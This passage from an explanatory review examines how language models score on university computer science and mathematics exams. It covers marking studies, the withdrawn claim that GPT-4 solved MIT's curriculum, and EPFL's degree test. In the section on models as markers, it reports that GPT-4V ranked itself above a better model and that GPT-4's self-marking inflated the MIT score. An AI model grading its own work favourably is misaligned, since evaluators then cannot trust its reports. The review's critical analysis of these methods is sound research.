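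Other tests have found much larger effects. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites losses of 13% to 75% from reordering, and recommends changing the order across trials as the only workable remedy for models available only through a company's service. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), on the American law school admission test, describes a thorough design in which the researchers shuffle the options, compare the scores before and after, and collect five answers to every question.

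A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. One course question asks how many times a program prints an X in a loop over `range(2, 6)` inside a loop over `range(1, 7)`. A Python range includes its first number and leaves out its last, so the outer loop runs six times, the inner loop runs four times on each pass, and the answer is 24. Someone who thinks a range leaves out its first number and includes its last would also get 24. The prompt told GPT-4 not to explain its answers, and the researchers examined its reasoning only for questions it got wrong, so the study can't show how many right answers came from wrong reasoning.

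Asking for a program's output without listing options removes the effect of option order and makes a blind guess almost certain to fail. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) has the model write what a program returns for a given input, and a computer checks the answer. A mistaken understanding of the code can still lead to the right output by accident.

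### The projects and the change of verdict

Practical Programming with Python also has eight projects, worth 760 points, which the researchers split into 69 activities. The models could revise their programs in response to the autograder's comments. GPT-3.5 got 53.6% of the points on first submissions and 66.4% after feedback. GPT-4 got 71.7% and 83.4%.

Feedback helped most when it identified the fault directly. When the autograder reported that a book's page count was text instead of a whole number, GPT-3.5 fixed that and a similar field that the feedback hadn't mentioned. In another task, GPT-3.5 had to extract the area code from a phone number but started the cut one character too early. The feedback listed wrong and missing codes, such as "(53" and "813", but didn't show where to cut, and GPT-3.5 moved the cut to another wrong place. GPT-4 still had trouble with minor formatting. It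 shortened lines of more than 100 characters when the autograder flagged them, but couldn't shorten an 81-character line to meet a stricter limit of 79.

GPT-4 did worst on the project about debugging, testing and packaging, scoring 42 of 95 points after 34 resubmissions. The researchers didn't attempt two of the project's tasks, worth 24 points, because they required moving files or using a command line. Human students could also see a report showing which lines their tests had missed, while the model got only a percentage.

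When Savelka and colleagues graded GPT-3.5, they required 70% in each of the course's eight units and 75% overall. The project counted for 80% of each unit's grade and the test for 20%. They assumed that a model would get full marks for the short reflective text that goes with each project. GPT-3.5 passed four units and got 67.3% overall, so it failed the course. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives about 83% overall, but it would also have failed because it got only 57.6% in software development and 67.2% in data analysis.

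The later paper nevertheless describes GPT-4 as confidently passing the courses. Savelka and colleagues acknowledge that the project course's grading scheme isn't stable, and that GPT-4's project score would be enough only if the course sets no minimum for each project. GPT-4 passed every test in the two courses with only multiple-choice tests, but a single sitting can't show that it would do so reliably.

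In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a research group published a paper with a title saying that GPT models "struggle" with questions about code. By June the same group had published *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, with a subtitle saying that the models "no longer struggle" to pass programming assessments. The earlier measurements weren't wrong, but they were for text-davinci-003, while the paper's title referred to language models in general.

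The advice to teachers also changed. Savelka and colleagues had earlier suggested that instructors could discourage copying by setting more tasks with strict output formats, bugs to fix or messy data. After GPT-4, they argued that tests designed around a model's weaknesses probably wouldn't work for long, and they recommended code reviews and oral exams instead. The new advice seems better, though GPT-4 still lost most of its points on the projects that had been hardest for GPT-3.5.

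### Multiple-choice tests from 2025 and 2026

A later paper by Raihan, Goswami and colleagues, *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on 100 multiple-choice questions from online Python and computer science courses. The scores were so close that the researchers suspect the questions had become too easy to separate the models. The same models differed far more at writing code. GPT-4o averaged 88.5% across four collections of problems, while Mistral, a small open model, averaged 35.4%.

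Models still differ in how well they answer harder questions. *MateInfoUB* (Dumitran, Moroianu and Bucă, 2025) tested models on 100 questions from a contest for final-year school pupils that also serves as an admission exam for computer science at the University of Bucharest. Each model answered every question three times. Gemini 2.5, a Google model, got 96.7% of the easy questions right, 85.6% of the medium ones and 76.7% of the hard ones. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, got 51.3%, 31.1% and 18.3%. In each of four years, all the pupils who had qualified for the final did better than Llama 3.3, and fewer than 2% of them did better than Gemini 2.5.

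The Bucharest study included two controls that the Python series lacked. Dumitran and colleagues also asked the questions without answer options, and found that having options helped the models only slightly. They also found that the models did better when they could write a Python program to compute the answer than when they had to rely on reasoning alone. A model that can run code no longer has to trace a program by reasoning alone, which was the main difficulty in 2023.

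A model's high score on one multiple-choice test is still a poor guide to its score on another. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), which covers 30 exams in the related subject of software testing, OpenAI's o3 scored 94.6% on its best exam and 60% on its worst.

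## Written exams marked by the course's own examiners

Algorithms exams require proofs, drawings and pseudocode, which a person usually has to mark. At the German universities of Tübingen and Karlsruhe, the people who mark the students' exams also marked answers from language models.

### An algorithms exam in Tübingen

Bordt and von Luxburg's exam in February 2023 had ten exercises worth four points each. Students had two hours and one handwritten sheet of notes. The experimenters gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the questions in 19 separate conversations and asked for short, precise answers. They did not refine the prompts or ask for step-by-step reasoning. When ChatGPT answered with code for a drawing, they drew the picture on the exam sheet by hand.

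Ten teaching assistants marked all the scripts in one room on one day, each taking one exercise. An experimenter was present and saw no sign that anyone had noticed ChatGPT's script. Bordt and von Luxburg write that some of the students' answers made little more sense than ChatGPT's strangest ones.

ChatGPT got 20.5 points, and the students averaged 23.9. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the experimenters gave it the same questions and used the same marking scheme, but this time the marking was not blind. GPT-4 got 24 points.

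| Exercise | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth of functions | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Multiple choice, mixed topics | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Data structures | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4. Hashing and minimum spanning trees | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Depth-first search | 2.5 | 3 |
| 6. Connected components | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Shortest paths | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8. Analysing and writing algorithms | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9. Dynamic programming | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10. Prove or disprove | 1 | 1 |
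| Total | 20.5 | 24 |

GPT-3.5 got full marks only on exercise 9, which many students found hard. The exercise gives a grid of numbers and asks for the route with the smallest total from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The smallest total for reaching a cell is its own number plus the smaller of the totals for the cell above and the cell to the left. GPT-3.5 wrote down this rule and turned it into correct pseudocode. It also did well on the other exercises that asked for pseudocode.

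ChatGPT did badly on exercises that involved carrying out a standard algorithm by hand, which were among the easiest for the students. In one, it had to place five numbers in a table of 11 boxes by multiplying each number by 7, adding 2 and taking the remainder after division by 11. The number 2, for example, gives 16, which leaves a remainder of 5, so it belongs in box 5. ChatGPT got no marks for its table. In another exercise, it had to draw a component graph, which merges each group of points that can reach one another into a single point. Such a graph can't contain a loop, because points on a loop can reach one another and would have been merged. ChatGPT drew one with many loops.

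The older GPT models had similar trouble predicting the output of Python programs. The grid problem is a textbook exercise, and a model may have seen some of its many published solutions. The result of running an algorithm on a particular graph probably isn't published anywhere, so the model has to work it out. GPT-4 did this correctly for one of the shortest-path questions but still got no marks on exercise 4.

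The exam sheet also stated that only a student's best nine exercises would count, so the highest possible total was 36. This did not lower ChatGPT's total, because it had scored zero on one exercise. The rule helped students mainly by letting them skip an exercise and spend the time on the others, which made no difference to ChatGPT because it had no time limit.

### One point for a wrong proof

If one assistant had not missed a half-point mistake, ChatGPT would have had 20 points, exactly the pass mark.

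Exercise 10 affected the result more. In a network whose connections have weights, a minimum spanning tree is the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links all the points. The task is to decide whether, if a network has only one such tree, every division of its points into two groups has a single lightest connection between the groups. This is false. Suppose a network has three points, A, B and C, and its only connections are from A to B and from B to C, each of weight 1. The only spanning tree uses both connections, but if B is in one group and A and C are in the other, the two connections tie for lightest.

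ChatGPT said the claim was true and wrote a proof of more than a page. It assumed that two connections tie, found another that costs no more, and wrongly concluded that this was a contradiction, when a third connection can have the same cost. The assistant gave the answer one point out of four. Without that point, ChatGPT would have scored 19.5 and failed.

Exercise 4 was about whether a certain procedure always finds a minimum spanning tree. ChatGPT correctly said that it doesn't, but when it tried to draw a counterexample, it produced a jumble of characters. It received no credit, although a wrong answer with a fluent argument had earned some.

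Both marks are defensible. Examiners give partial credit because a student who sets up a proof properly and then slips has usually learned something, and the credit measures how much. A language model can produce the form of a proof without the substance, and the marker has only the text to go on. The lecturers at Karlsruhe similarly found that students' well-written answers usually have good content, but some of the models' well-written answers had little.

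Partial credit also favours an examinee who never leaves a blank. GPT-3.5 earned points on nine of the ten exercises, though partly by answering short sub-questions correctly. A proof that earns one point out of four is useless to someone who wants to rely on the answers, and a total of 51% does not mean that each answer has a 51% chance of being correct.

### What the markers knew

A weakness of Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is that whoever marked GPT-4's answers knew GPT-4 had written them. GPT-4 gained 3.5 points over ten exercises, and marking that was more generous by about a third of a point per exercise could produce a gain of that size. Generous marking is unlikely to explain the gains on multiple-choice questions, which leave little room for it, but those gains account for only part of the difference.

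It is difficult to hide who wrote an answer if the models' answers look different from the students'. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Generating Code*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on an introductory data visualisation course at Harvard. The nine homework assignments involved essays, design and interactive charts. Three former teaching fellows marked the models' assignments mixed with past student work, without being told which was which. GPT-4 got 79.7% on the homework and GPT-3.5 got 75.2%.

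After marking, the teaching fellows also guessed who had written each assignment. They were right in 38 of 54 cases, wrong in 8 and unsure in 8, so the blinding worked only partly. Their clues included an odd mix of programming libraries and a map that ran half off the screen. They mistook informal comments in the code for a student's. The three fellows were also co-authors of the study and knew that some of the work came from a model, whereas the assistants in Tübingen had no reason to suspect this.

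The Harvard marks are a poor guide to how GPT compared with the class. Chen and colleagues chose only good student work for the mixture. They also regenerated a model's code whenever it failed to run, up to 30 times, so the marks are for the version that worked. GPT-3.5 typically needed dozens of attempts to produce code without errors.

Later tests did more to hide from markers which answers came from a model. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on a British experiment in which researchers invented 33 psychology students and submitted GPT-4's answers in their names to online assessments. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, flagged one paper as possibly not human, and the invented students did better on average than the real ones. For a Thai bar exam, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a procedure close to the one in Tübingen. The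 researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets that the human candidates used, replaced all names with numbers and shuffled the booklets. They had also told the models to write in the style of a handwritten student answer, which removes another clue but changes what is being tested.

Few studies mark the same answers both blind and unblinded, so the effect of blinding on marks is hard to estimate. At Durham, human markers gave student essays an average mark of 66.2 and AI essays 66.4, according to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). Language models marking the same essays gave the AI-written ones lower marks. Blinding presumably has little effect on short answers with a clear marking scheme, but ChatGPT passed in Tübingen by only half a point, so even a small effect could matter.

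### Ten exams in Karlsruhe

Dinh, Mullov and colleagues (2024) collected ten computer science exams, with 154 questions, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology for *SciEx*. The courses included databases, algorithms, computer graphics, human–computer interaction and several on machine learning. Seven models answered the questions one at a time, and the lecturers, who had mostly written the questions themselves, marked the answers as they would mark a student's.

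Three of the models accepted images. The other four received only the text of the 33 questions with figures, so they often lacked essential information. No model could draw, so the prompt asked them to describe any required drawing in words.

German grades run from 1.0, the best, to 5.0, and 4.0 is a pass. The last column covers only the English questions without images.

| | Average mark | German grade | Mark on English text questions |
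|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 2.4 | 69.2% |
| GPT-4V | 58.2% | 2.5 | 70.8% |
| Mixtral | 41.1% | 3.5 | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 3.7 | 56.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8% | 3.9 | 47.8% |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 4.2 | 48.0% |
| Llava | 21.5% | 4.3 | 42.4% |
| Students | 45.3% | 3.1 | 56.5% |

Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did clearly better than the average student. GPT-3.5 averaged a passing grade with less than a third of the marks, because the lecturers based the grade boundaries partly on the class's results. In Tübingen, the same performance would have been a clear fail.

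The lecturers labelled each question easy, medium or hard. Students and most of the weaker models did worse on the harder questions. Claude and GPT-4V did better on the harder questions than on the easy ones, and they beat the students by the most on the hard questions. Dinh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some easy questions recur every year in nearly the same form, so students learn a method for them that the models had never seen. Others involve simple calculation, which these models did badly, while many hard questions ask for a long text. The study tested neither explanation, but the lecturers reported that models miscounted the words in a passage and had trouble comparing numbers, which supports the explanation about calculation. In the theory exam, where most questions ask for proofs, only Claude and GPT-4V passed, and their proofs sometimes went wrong at the same points as the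 students' proofs.

The effect of language is harder to judge. Measured question by question, every model except GPT-3.5 beat the students in English, while in German their lead was smaller or they fell behind. Dinh and colleagues conclude that the models are better in English, but only two of the ten exams exist in both languages, so the English and German questions mostly come from different courses. The students also did much better on the English text questions (56.5%) than overall (45.3%), which suggests that those questions were easier. Claude led the students by about 13 points on those questions, slightly less than its 14-point lead on all the questions. Mixtral, an open model that can't take images, was nearly five points ahead of the students on them but four points behind on all the questions. The best test would be to compare results on the 38 questions that exist in both languages.

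The lecturers knew when an answer came from a model, but not which model. The students' scripts were handwritten, and the models tended to write at length, sometimes even when instructed to "answer briefly". Dinh and colleagues point out that length can raise a mark, since a longer answer is more likely to contain something correct, and that students under time pressure can't do the same. The students, however, had studied the course material. In the human–computer interaction exam, the models lost marks because they lacked information about what the lecturer had taught.

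### One exam per subject

The Karlsruhe average over ten exams is more reliable than the score on any one exam, but each exam had about 15 questions, and every course except databases had only one exam. The results are good evidence that Claude 3 Opus was better than Mixtral at university computer science in general, but they show little about how good either model was at a single subject such as algorithms.

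*Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of exam can matter. The researchers gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, all 33 questions from the eight first-year mathematics exams at University College London. They collected five independent answers to each question, copied them by hand into 40 scripts and mixed these with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of this when they began.

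ChatGPT averaged 71.1 out of 100 and the 128 students 69.1, a difference too small to show which did better. ChatGPT scored higher than the students in multivariable calculus (86.2 to 63.7) but lower in integration (53.8 to 66.8), so a test of only one course would have given the wrong idea about the other. In integration, ChatGPT relied on theorems that students learn in their third year and lost marks for assuming what it was supposed to prove. More runs would not have corrected this systematic mistake, but giving ChatGPT the lecture notes might have.

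Walker and colleagues also used the five answers per question to estimate how much ChatGPT's mark varies from run to run. They put the standard deviation at between 3.1 and 6.5 points out of 100, depending on the exam. GPT-3.5 in Tübingen was a different model on a different subject, but if its marks varied as much, the standard deviation would have been about 1.2 to 2.6 points out of 40. It passed by 0.5 points, so it could easily have failed if it had taken the same exam again.

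ChatGPT's average mark for the whole year had a standard deviation of 1.5, against 15.1 for the students. The students' figure is the spread between people, and a person who does well in one exam tends to do well in the others. ChatGPT's is the spread between runs of one program, and random variation on 33 separate questions mostly averages out. Its answers to any one question varied much more than its yearly average, so the low figure makes ChatGPT look more dependable than it is on a single question.

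### Newer models on written exams

The Tübingen and Karlsruhe marks are from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o's 71.1 in London, a low first-class mark, was already well above GPT-4's 24 out of 40 (60%), even allowing for the different subject. Walker and colleagues regard the London mark as a lower bound because they used one simple prompt and gave the model no course material.

Newer models also do much better at the kind of proof that GPT-3.5 got wrong in exercise 10. *GTBench* (2026) tested models on graduate-level graph theory, well beyond a second-year algorithms course. Human experts judged 81% of GPT-5's proofs correct. Every other model got fewer than a third right, and Mistral Large 3 got 12%, so in 2026 success on such proofs still depended heavily on the model. Aliyeva reports in *ChatGPT beat top Japanese university applicants in entrance exams* that ChatGPT 5.2 scored about 50 points more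 than the top applicant to the medical faculty on the University of Tokyo's written entrance exams, which cover school subjects. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

### Language models as markers

Lecturers can't mark every new model's answers, so Dinh and colleagues had models mark the same answers the lecturers had marked. They gave GPT-4V, Mixtral and Llama 3 the question, the answer and the maximum score. Some versions also included the official solution or examples of answers marked by a lecturer. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each model's marks and the lecturers' marks, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

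GPT-4V reached 0.948 for whole exams, but its best results for single questions were only a little above 0.7. The whole-exam figure is higher partly because errors in both directions cancel when the marks are added up, and partly because the seven models differed so much in ability that almost any sensible marker would put them in roughly the right order. It is also the best result from 14 versions of the prompt, though all of GPT-4V's versions reached at least 0.886. GPT-4V can therefore replace a lecturer well for ranking models, but much less well for marking a single answer. Even its average marks were off by up to 6.6 points, with the largest error for Qwen, which it wrongly ranked above Mixtral. Dinh and colleagues recommend the method for testing new models and advise against marking students with it.

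Mixtral was a poor marker. Without examples or official solutions, it gave full marks to about two thirds of the answers, and the lecturers agreed with fewer than one in five of those full marks. The official solution matters for newer models too. Lin (2026) found in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that inexpensive models marked about as reliably as the most advanced ones when given a detailed marking scheme. Removing the official answer as well as the scheme made the marks higher and much less consistent.

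Marks can also correlate highly even when one marker is much more severe than the other. A marker who gave every student 40 points less than the lecturer did would still have a correlation of 1 with the lecturer. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects that teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants, 0.74, but its marks were on average 41 points lower. GPT-6 Sol's were 48 points lower, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's only about 10. The models did not see the result of running the students' code, which may explain part of their severity.

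*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) used a stricter measure that falls when one marker is consistently harsher than the other. On this measure, 1 means identical marks, and values above 0.75 usually count as good. Eighteen models marked 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course, and their agreement with the teachers ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. All the models marked lower than the teachers. Most agreed closely with the majority verdict of the 18 models, which Jukiewicz says could mean either that the teachers were lenient or that the models shared the same faults. The models had no official answers and had to work out their own.

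Human markers also disagree with one another. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, pairs of human graders marked 570 students' computer vision exams out of 35 points and differed by 2.61 points on average. The best model differed from the average of the two graders by 1.64 points. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two graders' marks removes some of their errors, but the same model also did better than a single human grader in a fairer test.

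Partial credit was again the weak point. When the researchers added a short instruction to mark harshly, 14 of 17 open models gave marks that were far off, and three gave almost everyone zero. Two of the three models they examined closely stopped awarding marks at all because of one sentence, which said never to give partial credit if the task doesn't run correctly. Commercial models became stricter but still marked sensibly. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, compared successive AI systems on the same handwritten physics exam and found that agreement with human markers had improved substantially since 2024. Some of the remaining disagreements were about how much credit an incomplete answer deserves, which human examiners also disagree about.

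Models are least trustworthy as markers when their own answers are among those being marked. When GPT-4V marked without the official solutions, it always ranked itself above Claude, although the lecturers had ranked Claude first. A 2023 claim that GPT-4 could solve MIT's mathematics and computer science curriculum also relied on a score that GPT-4 had inflated by marking its own answers.

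## The withdrawn claim that GPT-4 solved MIT's curriculum

In June 2023 Iddo Drori, a computer scientist at Boston University, posted a paper with 14 co-authors, including three professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from the courses MIT requires for its degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). The paper went viral within a day, and Drori withdrew it nine days after posting it.

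### From 90% to 100%

The researchers collected 4,550 questions with solutions from the weekly problem sets, midterms and final exams of 30 courses, ranging from introductory Python to topology. They then randomly selected 288 questions without images as a test set.

GPT-4 answered each question, and then GPT-4 also marked the answer by comparing it with the official solution. A question that received full marks was finished. Otherwise GPT-4 got another try with a more elaborate prompt. The reported share of solved questions rose with each addition:

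| What the prompt contained | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| Also three similar questions with solutions | 93% |
| Also an instruction to reason step by step | 95% |
| Also a request to criticise and improve the answer | 97% |
| Also the role of a named expert | 100% |

The rise from 90% to 100% amounts to about 29 questions.

The researchers chose the similar questions by converting each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar numbers, so a program can find the questions in the collection most similar to a given one.

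A Chinese news report, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), reprints the program that ran the test. For each question, the program obtained the names of three experts and prompted GPT-4 to answer as each of them. GPT-4 had up to five marked tries per expert: the plain question, the question with solved examples, the question with solved examples and step-by-step reasoning, and two rounds of self-criticism. It could submit up to 15 answers to one question, and a single full mark was apparently enough for the question to count as solved.

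### The official solution decides when to stop

Codex also had several tries per question, but under the same rules as the students. A proof that an MIT student hands in during a final exam is graded once. The MIT procedure could choose among its answers only because it had the official solution.

The procedure also passed a little information from the solution back to GPT-4. One of the self-criticism prompts described the previous answer as incorrect, and GPT-4 received it only if the marker had rejected that answer. Knowing whether an answer is right helps little with a proof but a lot with a multiple-choice question, and 16% of the test questions were multiple choice. Someone guessing blindly among four options will be right at least once in 15 tries about 99% of the time.

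With written answers, the marker's mistakes accumulate. Suppose the marker accepts a share e of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent of one another. If GPT-4 can't solve a question at all, the chance that at least one of its k answers gets through anyway follows the same formula as pass@k:

1 − (1 − e)^k

With e at 5%, this is 5% for one try, 40% for ten and 54% for fifteen.

The effect on a whole test can be large. Suppose GPT-4 could solve 60% of the questions and always got the others wrong. If the marker accepted 5% of wrong answers, the score would be 62% after one try per question and 81% after fifteen. If it accepted 20%, the scores would be 68% and 99%.

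It is too strong to assume that the marker's verdicts are independent, because a marker that rejects a wrong answer will usually reject the same answer again. But different prompts produce different answers, and the search ended as soon as the marker accepted one. The marker's mistakes also didn't cancel out, because GPT-4 got another chance if the marker rejected a good answer, but nothing corrected the mistake if it accepted a bad one.

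For the same reason, the table can't show which prompts helped. Asking the identical question again would also have raised the score, since the score could only go up. The gain from 95% to 97% may have come from self-criticism or just from two more tries.

The scores on the wider collection already suggested that the marker was generous. Zhang and colleagues reported GPT-4's results with the plain prompt on 3,825 question parts. It got 91% on open questions but only 81% on multiple choice, where a marker has the least room to be generous. It also got 89% on the 147 parts whose official solution is an image, although GPT-4 could produce only text. Some of those images may be easy to put into words, but a student who described a circuit diagram instead of drawing it would not normally expect a mark that high.

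### What three students found

Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, three EECS students in their last years at MIT, read the paper the morning after it appeared and within two hours suspected that the test set was flawed. They published their critique the next day.

They found at least ten questions that nobody could solve with the information given. One asked for a comparison of the weights of two disks as a variation on "problem 2", but problem 2 was missing. Another needed access to a live computer session. At least one entry was a statement rather than a question. According to 新智元, about 4% of the test set had defects of this kind.

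These ten questions were an unintended control. Without the solutions, GPT-4 should have failed all of them, which would have capped its score at about 96.5%, but it got full marks on every one. Either the marker accepted answers it should have rejected, or the prompts contained the solutions.

Some solutions reached GPT-4 through the three solved examples it was given with each test question. The students wrote a short program to find the longest stretch of text that each question shared with its examples, and in many cases the question and an example were identical or nearly so. The researchers should have excluded such copies. The students compared GPT-4 to someone "fed the answers to a test right before taking it". Anyone with the data set could see this leak, unlike contamination of the training data.

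The overlap measure probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Exam questions often have several parts that share a long introduction, so the examples for part (b) may include part (a), which has mostly the same text but a different answer. The model may get an intermediate result from such an example without getting the answer.

The students also found 14 duplicates among the 288 test questions, some identical and some differing by a few characters. The test therefore had slightly fewer distinct questions than it appeared to, and scoring the duplicates counted the same success or failure twice.

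In the prompt without examples, the program passed GPT-4's role and the exam question to a function in the wrong order. It therefore told GPT-4 that it was the exam question and asked it to answer the name of an expert. Wccftech (2023), a technology news site, describes the replies as too confused to grade. If the reported 90% for the prompt without examples came from this version of the program, the marking was probably inaccurate.

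### The partial recheck

Chowdhuri and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the test set without any examples and marked the answers by hand. Of the first 96 answers, a third of the set, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect. The rest were either mostly correct or answers to invalid questions. The paper had reported 90% for GPT-4 without examples.

With 96 answers, the confidence interval around 58% is about plus or minus 10 points. Counting the remaining tenth as correct would raise the result to 68%, still far below 90%. Leaked examples can't explain this gap, because the prompt had none. The marking and the repeated tries are more likely causes.

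The recheck was unfinished, however, and the students warned that they had not yet double-checked the marks. Some of the markers were volunteers with PhD-level knowledge who had contacted the students after reading the critique, so they may have expected to find mistakes. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* reports another interim figure from the rerun, 62.5%, so the estimate was still changing. The 58% is also the score for one plain prompt, and better prompts might legitimately have raised it.

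The students objected to the paper's method. 新智元 reports that Chowdhuri claimed only that the paper had failed to show that language models could pass MIT's courses, not that they were incapable of it.

### The withdrawal

Drori withdrew the paper on 24 June. The notice gives one reason, that he had not received permission to release the data or the model trained on it. (The researchers had also trained an open model, LLaMA, on the MIT questions.)

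On the same day, three of the co-authors, the MIT professors Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, published a statement. Wccftech quotes them as saying that Drori had posted the paper "without the consent of many of his co-authors" and after hearing of problems that needed correction. The statement ends, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree."

The permission dispute covered the use of the questions as well as their release. According to Solar-Lezama, the MIT instructors had not permitted the use of their course materials, although Drori had assured him that they had (iSchools, *News Feature*, 2023, summarising a report in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*).

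Drori's withdrawal notice does not address the unsolvable questions, the leaked solutions or the marking. Some of his position can be reconstructed from slides for a talk in February 2023, four months before the paper. In them, Drori (2023) already wrote that his methods solved the entire curriculum, and listed "multiple attempts by self error correction" among those methods. Zhang and colleagues also described the sequence of prompts and the marking by GPT-4, so a reader could have worked out from the paper that the marks controlled the retries.

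It is reasonable to test a model that corrects its own errors, and a student could use one. The test must then let the model stop on its own, and the researchers should consult the official solution only once, at the end. In the MIT test, the official solution determined whether GPT-4 got to correct itself. Zhang and colleagues listed the slowness of GPT-4's marking among the limitations of their work, but did not list its accuracy.

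### How the EPFL study arrives at 85%

A year later, researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, also tested GPT-4 across degree programmes. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) used 5,579 questions in English and French, which teachers had volunteered from 50 science and engineering courses. These courses cover between a third and two thirds of the required courses in nine programmes. As at MIT, the questions came from assignments and exercises as well as exams. Of the EPFL questions, 62% were multiple choice.

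The university's announcement, EPFL's *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), leads with a figure of up to 85% for the share of questions that GPT-4 got right. That figure depends on combining eight different prompts. One was a plain request, one added a similar solved question, and one had GPT-4 answer in the role of several experts. Three asked for reasoning before the answer, and two had GPT-4 review its first answer. Borges and colleagues counted the results in several ways:

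| How the answers were counted | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 55.9% |
| One prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 65.1% |
| The most common result of the eight prompts | 65.8% |
| The best result of the eight prompts | 85.1% |

The highest figure, 85.1%, assumes a student who can't produce the right answer but can recognise it among as many as eight. Borges and colleagues state this assumption and describe 65.8% as the score for a user with no knowledge of the subject. The higher figure resembles pass@k, with eight different prompts in place of eight runs of the same prompt. On a question with four options, eight blind guesses would include the right one 90% of the time. GPT-4's answers were much better than blind guesses, but when they varied between two options, the eight were likely to include the right one, which helps only a student who can tell which it is.

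The 85.1% includes partial credit on open questions. GPT-4 graded each answer as correct, mostly correct, mostly incorrect or incorrect, worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 and 0 points. The best-of-eight score takes the highest of the eight grades, so a question whose best answer was only mostly correct still adds 0.66. The most common result also depends on the type of question. A student can find the most common of eight multiple-choice answers by counting, but for open questions the researchers took the most common grade, which a student wouldn't have.

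Co-author Anna Sotnikova says in the announcement that GPT-4 reached 65% with the most basic prompt. In the paper, the plain prompt got 55.9%, so a student who simply pasted in the question would have got a little over half marks. Reaching 65% took an instruction to reason step by step, but that is easy enough to add that her point about untrained students largely holds.

The EPFL design avoids the main fault of the MIT test, in which the solutions were used to decide when to stop prompting. At EPFL, every prompt ran on every question, whether or not an earlier answer had been right. Borges and colleagues also published the score for a single prompt next to the best of eight, and they removed duplicate questions before the test.

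One of the eight prompts may have had a milder form of the leak. Borges and colleagues chose its solved example by using embeddings to find the most similar question in the collection, much as the MIT researchers had. Because they had also copied the shared introduction of each multi-part question into all its parts, the example for part (b) could easily be part (a) with its solution. This can't have affected the plain prompt, but it may have raised the 85.1% figure, which counts a question as solved if any of the eight prompts succeeded.

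### Marks and passes at EPFL

Borges and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark the open answers because there were 33,904 of them. They checked its marks against those of 28 teachers from 11 courses, who graded 3,732 answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. GPT-4's grades were on average only about 2.75% higher than the teachers'.

The average difference is small, but GPT-4 graded some answers too generously and others too harshly. It called 74% of the answers that the teachers judged incorrect "mostly incorrect", which is worth a third of a point. That partial credit alone would give a model that was always wrong about 24% of the marks. But GPT-4 gave its top grade to only 61% of the answers that the teachers considered correct. These errors roughly cancel over all the courses, but often not within a single course. The average gap within a course between the teachers' and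 GPT-4's grades was 8.5%, and in one course it was 26%.

The gaps within courses matter because a student passes or fails one course at a time. Based on the most common result of the eight prompts, GPT-4 got at least 50% in 91.7% of the courses in the computer science bachelor's programme, at least 60% in 66.7% of them and at least 70% in half. Its scores in many courses are therefore close enough to a plausible pass mark for an error of 8.5 points to change the outcome.

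The study also left out some of EPFL's grading rules. Some courses deduct points for wrong multiple-choice answers, and many give part of the grade for laboratory work or projects, which the data set doesn't include. The researchers dropped about 57% of the questions they had collected, many because they relied on a diagram or graph, and expect that GPT-4 would have scored lower with those questions included. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the title suggests, which is that in 2023 an unsupervised student with no knowledge of the subject could have got half marks on the text questions of most courses.

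On the 197 questions with student marks, GPT-4 mostly did well where students did well. The exceptions were problems with long derivations or calculations, which GPT-4 mostly failed while students scored between 50% and 90%. It did best in courses with a lot of text or code, such as software engineering.

### Ten modules in Krefeld

In a smaller study, *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, Krüger and Gref (2023) tested models on ten modules of one computer science degree at the Niederrhein University of Applied Sciences in Krefeld, Germany. They gave each model one general introduction, which asked for brief answers, and marked its first answer to each question. Eight of the modules had written exams and two had simulated oral exams.

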